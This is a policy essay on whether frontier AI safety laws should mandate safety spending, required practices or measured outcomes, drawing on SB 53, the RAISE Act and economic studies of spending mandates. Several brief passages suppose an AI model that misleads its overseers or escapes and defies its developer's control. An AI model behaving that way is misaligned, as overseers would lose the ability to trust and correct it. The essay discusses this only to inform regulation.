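# Should AI safety rules mandate spending levels, required practices or measured outcomes?

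## What would each kind of rule require of an AI developer?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Lawmakers fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, attack critical computer systems or escape its developer's control, and they have been writing rules to prevent this since 2023. President Biden signed an executive order with reporting duties that year, but President Trump rescinded it. California enacted a law for frontier developers in September 2025 and New York did so that December. The European Union's AI Act also puts duties on largely the same companies.

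A spending rule sets how much money, computing power or staff an AI developer must devote to safety. A practice rule requires the developer to take specific steps, such as testing its models, writing plans, keeping documents or admitting auditors. An outcome rule requires the developer to achieve a result or stay within a limit, but lets it choose how.

### One aim, written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The clauses and numbers below are invented examples.

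A spending rule might read: "A frontier developer shall devote at least 5 per cent of its yearly research spending to preventing biological misuse of its models." Staff biologists, software that screens users' requests, and research on removing virology papers from the training data would all count towards the total. A firm would comply once it had spent the money, even if its next model gave a novice step-by-step instructions for growing a pathogen. A firm that solved the problem for less than 5 per cent would still have to spend the rest to comply.

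A practice rule might read: "Before releasing a model, the developer must have ten biologists with laboratory experience spend 200 hours trying to get weapons-related help from it, and file the results with the regulator." An inspector can check the biologists' names, their hours and the filing. But compliance doesn't depend on the results, so under this rule a developer could file alarming findings and still release the model.

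An outcome rule might read: "The developer shall not release a model from which expert testers can obtain workable instructions for more than two of twenty listed laboratory steps, beyond what published sources already contain." The developer could comply by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, screening requests, restricting who can use the biology features, or withholding the model. If the model is too weak to help, the developer need not do any of these.

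The practice clause and the outcome clause are easy to confuse because both involve biologists probing a model. The practice clause requires the test to take place, while the outcome clause sets the score the model must get.

### Means and ends

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, set out a more general version of this distinction in 2010, and a committee of the US National Academies adapted it for a 2018 report on high-hazard industries. That report's chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* separates rules that command a means (an action, a technology or a practice) from rules that command an end. It also separates "micro" rules, which target one contributor to a problem, from "macro" rules, which direct the firm's attention to the whole problem. Combining the two distinctions gives four designs, and the last column of this table applies each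 to the biological-weapon case.

| Design | Common names | Example from other fields | Biological-weapon version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Prescriptive, technology-based | Install a particular type of valve | Screen every request with a specified kind of filter |
| Macro-means | Management-based, safety case | Analyse risks and run a safety management programme | Write and follow a plan against biological misuse |
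| Micro-ends | Performance-based | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time | Keep what expert testers can obtain below a set level |
| Macro-ends | Liability, general duty | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Pay damages if the model contributes to an attack |

Practice rules fill the top two rows and outcome rules fill the bottom two. The committee's examples don't include a spending floor, but it belongs on the means side because it requires the firm to act. It is an unusual means rule because it leaves the firm almost as free as an outcome rule does, without requiring any result. A valve requirement, by contrast, specifies exactly what the firm must do.

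The outcome clause above is a micro-ends rule because nobody can sensibly enforce the macro version in advance. A regulator counting deaths from engineered pathogens would record zero year after year until, perhaps, a catastrophe. So the clause measures something earlier in the causal chain, much as a drill tests an evacuation before there is a fire. Liability does apply to the final harm, but the National Academies say it may deter too little, because firms may believe the accident will never happen and because bankruptcy and insurance limit what they could lose. The damage from a pandemic would exceed what any AI company could pay.

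Practice rules range from measures the regulator prescribes, as in the clause with ten biologists and 200 hours, to management-based regulation. Under management-based regulation, the firm must study its own risks, write its own plan for reducing them, follow the plan and revise it. Food processors and chemical plants already work under such rules. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) points out that people sometimes mislabel these rules "performance-based", although they set no level of performance. A politician who promises "performance-based" AI regulation may therefore mean a limit on danger or only a duty to write a plan.

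California's law, SB 53, is close to the management-based end. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, meaning a plan for assessing and reducing the catastrophic risks of its models. Those risks include "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, where the model would contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The developer must describe how it decides whether a model has such abilities, what it does about them, and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't prescribe a particular test or passing score. The figure of 50 people defines which dangers the plan must address, and is not a limit on harm like one in an outcome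 rule. The developer can also rewrite the plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

Coglianese thinks this looseness suits the technology. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed rules need a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes, and that AI meets neither condition. A single model has countless uses, its design changes quickly, and the developer knows far more about it than the regulator does. As an example of a prescriptive rule that fails, they give a ban on racial variables in AI tools, which does not end discrimination if the system can pick up the same pattern from postal codes. They also doubt that uniform performance tests would work for general-purpose models, because the outputs of concern are too numerous or too hard for an outsider to monitor.

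The argument is strong against a rulebook for AI as a whole but weaker against a rule on biological weapons, which concerns one harm that people can describe in some detail before it occurs. Coglianese and Crum themselves accept that a regulation might dictate the response to a well-specified risk. For instance, it might require a chatbot to point a user who asks about self-harm to a crisis line. The National Academies observe that regulators in older industries also tend to combine management-based safety rules with rules on specific sources of risk.

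### Who the law covers is a separate question

Nearly every AI law opens with numbers, and most of them are coverage thresholds, which determine who must comply rather than what they must do. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion elementary calculations), including any later rounds of training on the same model. A firm that trains one is a frontier developer. It becomes a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses nearly the same figures. It excludes companies that only use other firms' models or build products on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

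A threshold based on spending can be confused with a spending mandate. New York's law as first signed defined a large developer partly as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, according to JD Supra. Legislators had already agreed to replace that test with the revenue figure, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, sorts companies by revenue and by what they spend on AI development, according to BillTrack50's summary. These provisions all count what companies spend on building AI, and none of them requires spending on safety.

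A firm that spends less than a spending threshold falls outside the law, whereas under a spending rule, a firm that spends less than the required minimum breaks the law. A firm near the threshold therefore gains by reporting low costs, while a firm near the required minimum gains by reporting high ones.

Small changes in wording can greatly change which models and developers a rule covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, shows this in the drafts of SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* reasonably expected to perform as well as those models, so it would have continued to cover capable models as training became more efficient. The final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so falling prices would have taken some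 models out of its scope. SB 53 also became narrower as it moved through the legislature. Its revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Computing power appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts and others can check it afterwards. But it is only a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for danger. SB 53's framework duties apply to frontier models, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is exempt however capable it is. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year fell below that threshold, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold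 to 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. The European Union already uses 10^25 as one of several ways a model can qualify.

Rules can still use thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, with safeguards then chosen based on the findings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to provide for replacing both the metric and the number.

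Two other kinds of threshold do affect a developer's duties. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers further obligations. For example, a rule might require a developer to guard a model more closely once it can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen. A risk threshold is a maximum acceptable probability and severity of harm. A rule based on a risk threshold is an outcome rule. A rule based on a capability threshold is a practice rule if crossing the threshold obliges the developer to take set steps, and an outcome rule if it obliges the developer to achieve a set level of safety.

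### Who has proposed or enacted each kind

Spending rules for AI remain a proposal. In 2023 prominent researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on companies to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. The California, New York and EU laws don't set a minimum share.

Legislatures in California, New York and the European Union have enacted mostly practice rules. The FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) announced on 23 July 2026, would add national duties of the same type, including audits and risk-management frameworks.

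Outcome rules written for frontier models are still mostly proposals. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt "common limits" on measured properties of their models, and commit not to cross each one until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. These limits would be voluntary, and would apply to models' abilities rather than the harm they cause. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, listing the proposal's drawbacks. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wants legislation to include "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves, alongside risk assessments and audits, as he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Ordinary liability for harm already applies, and Amodei would keep it alongside regulation and rely on neither alone, in a passage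 that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The FRONTIER Act falls near the border between a practice rule and an outcome rule. Licensed outside bodies would judge whether the plans and practices of the very largest developers are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That review would be a judgement about practices, but it would become an outcome rule if a regulator put a number on "acceptable".

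### Three tests

Governments choosing between these designs face three recurring questions. One is how easily firms can game the rule by meeting its letter without serving its purpose. Under the spending clause, a developer could count its existing cybersecurity team as "biological misuse" spending. Under the practice clause, it could set its ten biologists to work on easy questions, and under the outcome clause, it could train the model to refuse the twenty listed steps and little else. Pachocki's limits, which would rest partly on pretraining loss, could raise the same problem. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of its training. Kaplan warned that a cap on this measure alone could push developers to do more of the later training instead, according to Radar Digital. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, yet scored 130,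 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability.

Verifiability is how well an outsider can tell whether a firm has complied. The National Academies rate prescriptive rules as the easiest to monitor. Checking a limit on results can require costly or unreliable measurement, and judging a management plan takes expertise the agency may lack. In the biological case, an inspector could confirm the 200 hours from a timesheet, but confirming the two-in-twenty limit would require access to the model, a fresh team of biologists, and questions the developer had not seen.

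The remaining test is the effect on innovation. A rule can slow the development of useful AI, which concerned SB 53's drafters when they wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It can also speed or stifle the search for better safety methods. A law that names a particular request filter gives a developer little reason to invent a better one, and may require it to keep running the old filter after a better one exists. The two-in-twenty limit would reward a developer for inventing a better filter, provided the twenty steps are a fair sample of what an attacker needs.

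## When is it better to regulate effort, and when results?

Limiting test scores works only if the test is good, while requiring safeguards works only if the regulator knows which ones to require. Economists and legal scholars have studied for decades which of the two a government is more likely to get right. Most of their theory predates modern AI, and its usual examples are schoolteachers, meat packers and liquor shops.

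### What a regulator can measure, and how alike the firms are

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage at which a government steps in. Management-based regulation applies to a firm's planning, prescribed measures to its actions, and outcome rules to its results. Any of the three would do if research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing. Because they cost money, the choice depends on how expensive it is to measure the result the public cares about, and on how alike the firms are. Firms count as alike only if most of them run similar operations and their technology stays fairly stable over time.

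| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology changes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Outcome rule or prescribed measures | Outcome rule |
| **Results costly to measure** | Prescribed measures | Management-based regulation |

A regulator can require one good safeguard everywhere if firms are alike, but if they differ, the same safeguard will waste money at some plants and do too little at others. An outcome rule avoids this problem by letting each firm look for its own cheapest way to meet the limit, but it works only if someone can measure the result. Neither approach suited meat processing, because plants varied too much for one set of instructions and inspectors could not detect bacteria by looking at carcasses and sniffing them. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required each plant to identify where in its process it could control contamination,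 set its own limits at those points and monitor them.

Coglianese and Lazer use "measure" broadly enough to include indirect estimates. For example, a regulator can calculate how much carbon dioxide a power station emits from the fuel it burns. Nobody has found an equivalent way to estimate the danger of an AI system. Computing power is the nearest candidate, but it tracks danger too loosely.

The scheme doesn't include spending rules, but the same reasoning extends to them. A regulator can set a spending floor without knowing the right safeguard or judging a plan. However, the floor works only if extra spending improves safety fairly reliably. It therefore suits an industry that knows what to do but spends too little on it, and does little for one that lacks the knowledge.

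Management-based regulation can discourage firms from looking for hazards, as an example from Coglianese and Lazer shows. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that studying its operations will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study will reveal a hazard the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the study's average value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not do it. A firm that has already done the study has a reason to hide what it found. An AI developer that must delay a product whenever it finds a dangerous ability has the same reason to avoid thorough testing.

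A law that forces firms to act on their findings must therefore also force them to investigate, and must let inspectors see the data behind the plan. Massachusetts takes a gentler approach to toxic chemicals, requiring firms to write plans for using less of them but not to carry the plans out, on the theory that many firms will find savings and act on their own. That works where the firm's interests largely match the public's. Coglianese and Lazer think they usually don't, in which case the government has to make firms both write the plans and carry them out.

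If a planning duty requires only "appropriate" procedures, inspectors can't apply it consistently, and firms can exploit the ambiguity. But if it specifies every step, firms lose the freedom that justified this kind of rule.

### Work that no test counts

Even a regulator with an accurate test usually measures only part of what it wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the paper's model, the critics are right when an employer can measure only some of what it wants from a worker and the worker finds each extra hour of effort harder than the last. Rewarding the measured tasks then draws effort away from the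 others.

A hypothetical example shows how much safety can be lost this way. An AI developer has ten safety teams. Some work on a hazard that a legal test measures, such as the twenty laboratory steps, and the others work on hazards that no test covers, such as a model that misleads the people overseeing it. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, so let total safety be the square root of the number of teams on tested work plus the square root of the number on untested work.

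| Teams on tested work | Teams on untested work | Safety from tested work | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the developer moves every team to the tested work, the measured figure rises by 41 per cent while total safety falls by 29 per cent. Five teams split evenly between tested and untested work would have produced the same total of 3.16, so the test has in effect wasted half the workforce. Moving the last team reduces total safety more than moving the previous four combined.

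How strict the limit is therefore matters a good deal. A rule that required 2.2 on the tested work would not make the developer reassign any teams, while one that required 3 would take nine of the ten. The loss in the table also depends on the number of teams staying fixed. If the developer hired four more teams, it could put nine on the tested work, keep five on the rest and end up safer than before.

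Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for how strongly the employer should reward the measured task. If the measurement is perfect, the best reward per unit of tested work is

B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value of a little more tested work, B₂ is the value of a little more untested work, and d is the amount of untested work the worker drops for each extra unit of tested work. If the two are equally valuable and the worker swaps one for the other, the best reward is zero. The employer should pay a flat wage and ignore a perfectly accurate test. The formula can also point the other way. When doing one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the employer should reward the tested task more. Some safety research may be like this: a technique for reading a model's internal workings, developed to pass a biology test, might also help reveal deception.

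The paper describes two remedies an employer can use besides weakening the reward. The employer can restrict the worker's other activities, which matters most when the work itself is hard to measure. The employer can also divide the jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one person under strong incentives and the rest to someone else.

These remedies don't all carry over from an employer to a regulator. In the model, an employee on a flat wage doesn't mind how the employer divides the day between tasks, but an AI developer does, because customers pay it well to build products. If the regulator drops its test for fear of distorting safety work, the developer may move its safety teams to products. The best theoretical argument for a spending rule is that requiring a minimum number of safety staff keeps those people out of product work without favouring the hazards that have tests, though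 it can't make them do anything useful.

### Enforcing a rule in advance, or punishing afterwards

A well-designed rule is worth little if it is too expensive to enforce. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, use this to explain why governments so often ban or cap an activity when economists would tax it. A tax on Sunday liquor sales is better in principle than a ban, because customers who badly want a bottle can pay extra for it. But a ban is easier to enforce, because an inspector can drive past and see whether a shop is open. To catch shops that avoid the tax by recording Sunday sales as Saturday sales, the inspector has to go through their books.

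Suppose a conviction is worth $10,000 to an enforcer, proving a case costs $4,000, and discovering an unpaid tax costs a further $8,000. Enforcers will pursue shops that break a ban, because each case costs them $4,000, but ignore shops that evade the tax, because each case costs $12,000. If discovery cost only $3,000, they would pursue both, and the government should choose the tax. The government could also get enforcers to pursue tax evasion by offering larger rewards, but that would encourage them to bring false cases too.

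The ban in Glaeser and Shleifer's model shuts down the whole industry, including the firms that do more good than harm. It beats an unenforced tax only because they assume that the industry does net harm when unrestrained, and many people would reject that assumption for AI. A required test with ten biologists is also a crude rule, but a milder one, since it takes up some hours of work rather than shutting down an industry.

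When violations are easy to detect, outsiders can also help enforce the rule. Neighbours and competitors can see that a shop is open, but they can't see its accounts. Similarly, anyone can check online whether a Californian developer has published its safety framework, but only someone with access to the model and considerable expertise could tell whether the developer estimated its risks honestly.

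A government could also forgo rules in advance and make firms pay for the harm they cause. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School worked out when this fails. In the model, a firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society is best off if the firm minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The firm's own expected cost is

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

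where q is the chance that somebody sues and y is everything the firm owns. According to Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the firm therefore takes the care that would suit an accident costing only q × min(h, y). Imagine a company with $50 billion in assets whose model might help cause a $1 trillion pandemic. If there is an even chance that nobody could trace the pathogen back to the model and sue, the company will take the care appropriate to a $25 billion accident.

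Fines imposed only after the harm are also limited by what the firm can pay. A regulator can avoid this limit by enforcing an outcome rule before release, blocking any model that fails the test.

Regulation fails differently in Shavell's model. The regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average, and safer firms spend too much while more dangerous ones spend too little. Combining regulation with liability often works better than using either alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed the standard, which lets the regulator set it lower. But if firms' assets are small enough relative to the harm, or lawsuits are unlikely enough, no firm exceeds the standard and liability adds nothing. These conditions fit an engineered pandemic better than a chatbot that gives one user harmful medical advice, since a large developer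 could easily pay for the latter harm.

The regulator may also know about a danger that firms underestimate. An intelligence agency, for instance, might know how close a terrorist group is to making a weapon. Liability then works even less well, because a firm takes precautions only against risks it believes in. As Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the law in practice broadly follows this logic, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly.

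### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a rule that leaves the product less safe than no rule at all, even though everyone obeys it. This is worse than the failures discussed so far, in which a badly chosen rule misdirects effort or goes unenforced.

The model has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement of the same size costs more than the last.

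In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, each company takes half of it, and adding an amount s of safety costs s². Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, safety reaches 0.5, and each earns a profit of 0.1875. If the law requires the specialist to deliver a final safety level of at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless and would still make a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. By the same arithmetic, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that floor, so a law could reduce safety by up to a quarter. Letting the companies renegotiate their shares doesn't remove the effect.

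The effect vanishes once the floor reaches 0.5, the level the companies would reach without regulation. Regulating both companies works even better. If the law requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Neither would go that far voluntarily, because each would be tempted to leave the work to the other. The law commits both to an agreement they would like to make, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

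This is all theory, without data from an actual market, and its assumptions fit product quality better than catastrophe. In the model, safety is a single number that the regulator can measure, penalties are strict enough that nobody breaks the rule, and customers pay for every increase in safety. If customers paid nothing for safety, companies would provide none voluntarily, so a weak minimum standard would have no voluntary safety to displace. A hospital will pay for a screening tool that makes fewer mistakes, but it has much less reason to pay extra to prevent a stranger from using the underlying AI model to make a pathogen. The California and New York laws also place duties on frontier developers, not on specialists alone, so they don't follow the pattern that backfires.

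### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Frontier developers are more alike than AI companies in general. When Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied for fixed rules, their examples include self-driving cars, social media and hiring software. A law for frontier developers covers a small group of companies that build similar products in broadly similar ways. But they don't meet the test's other condition, a stable technology. Prescribed measures therefore look most promising for parts of the business that change slowly, such as guarding the files that contain a trained model or reporting accidents to the government.

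Results are harder to measure for some hazards than for others. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for AI with a narrow job. For example, a regulator can test a car's AI-assisted brakes in the same way as any other brakes. The limit of two laboratory steps out of twenty is an attempt at a similar test for one misuse of a general model. An equivalent test for a model that escapes its developer's control is much harder to specify, and disasters are too rare for a regulator to judge firms by counting them.

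Results are therefore hard to measure for much of the danger, and the technology is changing fast. Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning favours management-based regulation under these conditions, but it depends on a regulator that can see a firm's data, judge whether the firm's plan fits the data, and check that the firm follows the plan. Even in meat processing, a far older industry, government auditors found in 2002 that inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' plans. An AI regulator would have to hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies it oversees.

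The regulator would also need to know what kind of failure it was dealing with. Coglianese and Crum distinguish a firm with bad aims, a firm with good aims that trains its system badly, and a system that defies both the firm and the regulator. They would match the strictness of the rule to the record, so after known failures the regulator might demand more frequent monitoring, more disclosure or prior approval of the plan. Required planning suits a firm that means well but makes mistakes. A firm with bad aims will write whatever plan passes, so the regulator needs penalties and its own evidence. If a system defies its developer, a plan helps only if it includes safeguards that still work when training has failed.

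## What happened where laws fixed a share of spending?

In theory, a spending rule could keep staff and money on safety work without pulling them towards the hazards that have tests. No government has tried one on AI developers, but several have tried similar rules on other firms. India tells large companies what share of profit to spend on social causes. The United States tells health insurers what share of premiums to spend on medical care, and China cuts the taxes of firms that spend enough on research. China and South Korea also make firms in dangerous industries budget a minimum for preventing accidents. Economists have studied the first three rules by comparing firms the rules affected with firms they didn't.

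### A legal minimum pulls firms from both sides

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires some companies to spend at least 2 per cent of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR) each year, which includes causes such as education, health, poverty relief and the environment. The rule covers any company with more than 50 million rupees in net profit (about $770,000), 10 billion rupees in sales or 5 billion in net worth. It is a "comply or explain" rule, so a company may spend less if it gives its reasons. A company that does neither faces a fine of 10,000 rupees (about $150) for the first day and 1,000 rupees for each further day. The authorities punished almost nobody, according to *Regulation-induced CSR* (Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu, 2021).

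Companies responded anyway. Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, tracked nearly 4,000 firms from 2012 to 2015 and compared changes at firms the law covered with changes at the rest. The share of covered firms that spent anything on social causes rose by about 33 percentage points relative to the others. Part of this rise may come from firms reporting spending they had already been doing, because most firms did not have to disclose it before 2015 and the study counts undisclosed spending as zero. But Chhaochharia and colleagues estimate that total annual spending tripled after the law, rising by about 100 billion rupees ($1.5 billion) to close to the sum the law prescribed.

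After India's law took effect, firms' social spending clustered around 2 per cent of profit, which it had not done before. Some firms cut their spending to that level. India's stock market regulator had made the 100 largest firms disclose their social spending a year early, and Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 profitable ones.

| Spending before the law | Firms | Average share of profit, 2014 to 2015 | Total spending, billion rupees |
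|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% to 1.5% | 14.1 to 22.6 |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% to 2.2% | 16.4 to 13.0 |

The ten generous firms cut their spending by 3.4 billion rupees, which offset 40 per cent of the 8.5 billion that the other 45 added. Total spending still rose by about 16 per cent.

Ten firms is a very small sample, and the law covered all the large firms, so none could serve as a comparison. Dharmapala and Khanna checked whether unusually high and low spenders were just drifting back towards the average each year. They looked at firms that began between 1 and 2 per cent of profit, above the typical firm's 1 per cent. Drift would have lowered these firms' spending, but it rose by 0.4 percentage points on average, so they seem to have been responding to the legal figure.

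India's more generous firms may have cut back because giving 4 per cent no longer marked them out as unusually public-spirited. Once every rival gives 2 per cent, a company has to give much more to stand out, and it may decide that the reputation isn't worth the money. A simpler possibility is that managers came to treat the number in the law as the normal amount. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak minimum lowers safety for a different reason: one company leaves the work to another. In both cases, though, the minimum is below what some firms were already doing. A safety minimum set below the budget of the most careful AI developer would carry the same risk of leading that developer to cut back.

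The Indian spending did expand schooling. Chhaochharia and colleagues compared company spending on education with the government's annual school census, which companies do not help compile. Each additional million rupees (about $15,000) spent in a district was associated with 49 more pupils, two more teachers and about a tenth of a new school. The whole gain was in private schools without state support, while enrolment in state-run schools fell slightly. This makes local economic growth or government spending a less likely explanation, since either should have helped state-run schools too. Per rupee, the companies achieved about as much as a typical state government, or slightly more.

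The companies also chose where the money went, and they favoured richer, more urban districts with higher literacy. A rule that fixes only the amount lets companies decide where to spend it.

### Renaming costs the firm already has

India's rules exclude spending that a company would have undertaken in the normal course of business, and they count pay for employees' time on social projects towards a 5 per cent cap on administrative costs. Firms could still replace advertising with social spending that also brought them publicity. Dharmapala and Khanna found that the share of covered firms that advertised fell after the law, which suggests that some of them paid for good causes out of the marketing budget. The schools and clinics did get the money, so this wasn't relabelling, but it cost the firms less than the headline figure.

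Relabelling is clear in a Chinese programme called InnoCom. It is a reward rather than a mandate, but a firm that falls just short loses the whole reward, much as it would incur a fine under a mandate. To qualify since 2008, large firms have had to report research spending of at least 3 per cent of sales, medium-sized firms 4 per cent and small firms 6 per cent. Firms that qualify pay 15 per cent tax on their profits instead of 25. A large firm with sales of 1 billion yuan and a taxable profit of 100 million would owe 25 million in tax if it reported 29 million of research spending. Reporting one million more would cut its tax by 10 million, provided it met the other conditions.

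*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used confidential tax returns to study how firms reached the threshold. Large firms clustered at 3 per cent, medium-sized firms at 4 and small firms at 6, and no group clustered at another group's figure. Foreign-owned firms, which already paid low taxes without the programme, did not cluster until the government ended that tax advantage in 2008.

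The researchers could detect relabelling because Chinese firms record research under administrative expenses, together with office salaries, travel and equipment. If firms were renaming office costs as research, their other administrative expenses should drop suddenly at the threshold, and they did. At large firms the drop equalled 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the research they had to report, though some of it could reflect real savings or better bookkeeping. Chen, Liu and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimate that relabelling made up 24.2 per cent of reported research on average, ranging from 4.3 per cent at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3 per cent at the ninetieth. Among equally productive firms, those with the fewest worthwhile research projects relabelled the most.

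Real research spending also rose, by 16.4 per cent at the median firm that joined the programme to get the tax cut. Combining the two estimates gives a rough idea of how much firms' reports can overstate the increase. A firm that would have spent 100 yuan on research without the programme would spend 116 with it and, if it relabelled at the average rate, report about 154. The reported rise would be 54 per cent, more than three times the real one.

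Firms didn't invent the whole amount because they risked being caught. Chinese tax authorities hold the invoices from a firm's suppliers and customers, which makes it risky to invent a purchase, and applicants also have to pass a special audit. Chen, Liu and colleagues estimate that overstating research spending slightly costs a firm little, but that the cost rises steeply as the overstatement grows.

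Concentrating audits on a limited number of firms also helps. The usual alternative to a threshold is a tax credit for every extra yuan of research, as in the United States. The study measures the tax revenue lost for each increase in real research. If nobody relabelled under the credit, this figure would be 0.15, compared with 2.5 for InnoCom. But far more firms would claim a credit, so auditors could check each one less closely. If relabelling were as common as it is under InnoCom, the credit's figure would rise to 4.13.

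In the researchers' simulations, a bigger tax cut led firms to do more real research but also raised the share of reported research spending that was relabelled, by almost ten percentage points in the most extreme case. A government that raised the penalty for missing a safety minimum, without adding auditors, should expect a similar result.

### Real spending with no clear benefit

A firm can also meet a spending rule honestly and still defeat its purpose. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, sets a minimum "medical loss ratio", the share of premiums that an insurer spends on its customers' medical claims. The minimum is 80 per cent for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and 85 per cent for those sold to large employers. Since 2011 an insurer that falls short has had to refund the difference. The section of the act that created the rule is titled "Bringing Down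 the Cost of Health Coverage".

If an insurer must spend at least 80% of premiums on claims, and it collects $100 but pays only $79 in claims, it must refund $1. If it lets claims rise to $80, it refunds nothing and is no worse off, so it has no reason to bargain with a hospital over that last dollar. The rule also caps the insurer's margin as a percentage of premiums, so higher claims allow a larger margin in dollars. With $80 in claims, the insurer can charge at most $100 and keep $20 for administration and profit, but with $100 in claims it can charge $125 and keep $25, if customers will pay that much.

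In *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018) used data from 2005 to 2013 to compare insurers whose ratios had been too low in the five years before the act with insurers that already complied. Claims costs at the low-ratio insurers rose by nearly the full amount of their shortfall. The increase was 7 per cent for individual policies and, less certainly, 2 per cent for employers' policies. Premiums did not change. Insurers cut administrative spending slightly, but by far too little for relabelling it as claims to explain the rise.

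The study can't isolate the rule's effect on the whole industry, because other parts of the reform took effect at about the same time and affected every insurer. It does show that insurers below the minimum changed sharply relative to the rest. Insurers below the 80 per cent minimum covered 52 per cent of people with individual policies in 2010 and 30 per cent by 2013.

It is harder to say whether patients gained. Higher claims could mean more generous cover and more treatment, or that hospitals charged more for the same treatment because insurers had stopped negotiating prices. Cicala and colleagues decline to judge whether society benefited overall. The law compels higher ratios, which would rise just as much if the extra money were wasted. Yet the federal agency in charge regularly cites rising ratios and refunds, which came to more than $1 billion for 2011 alone, as proof that the rule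 works. An AI developer required to spend a set percentage on safety could likewise pay its contractors twice as much for the same tests.

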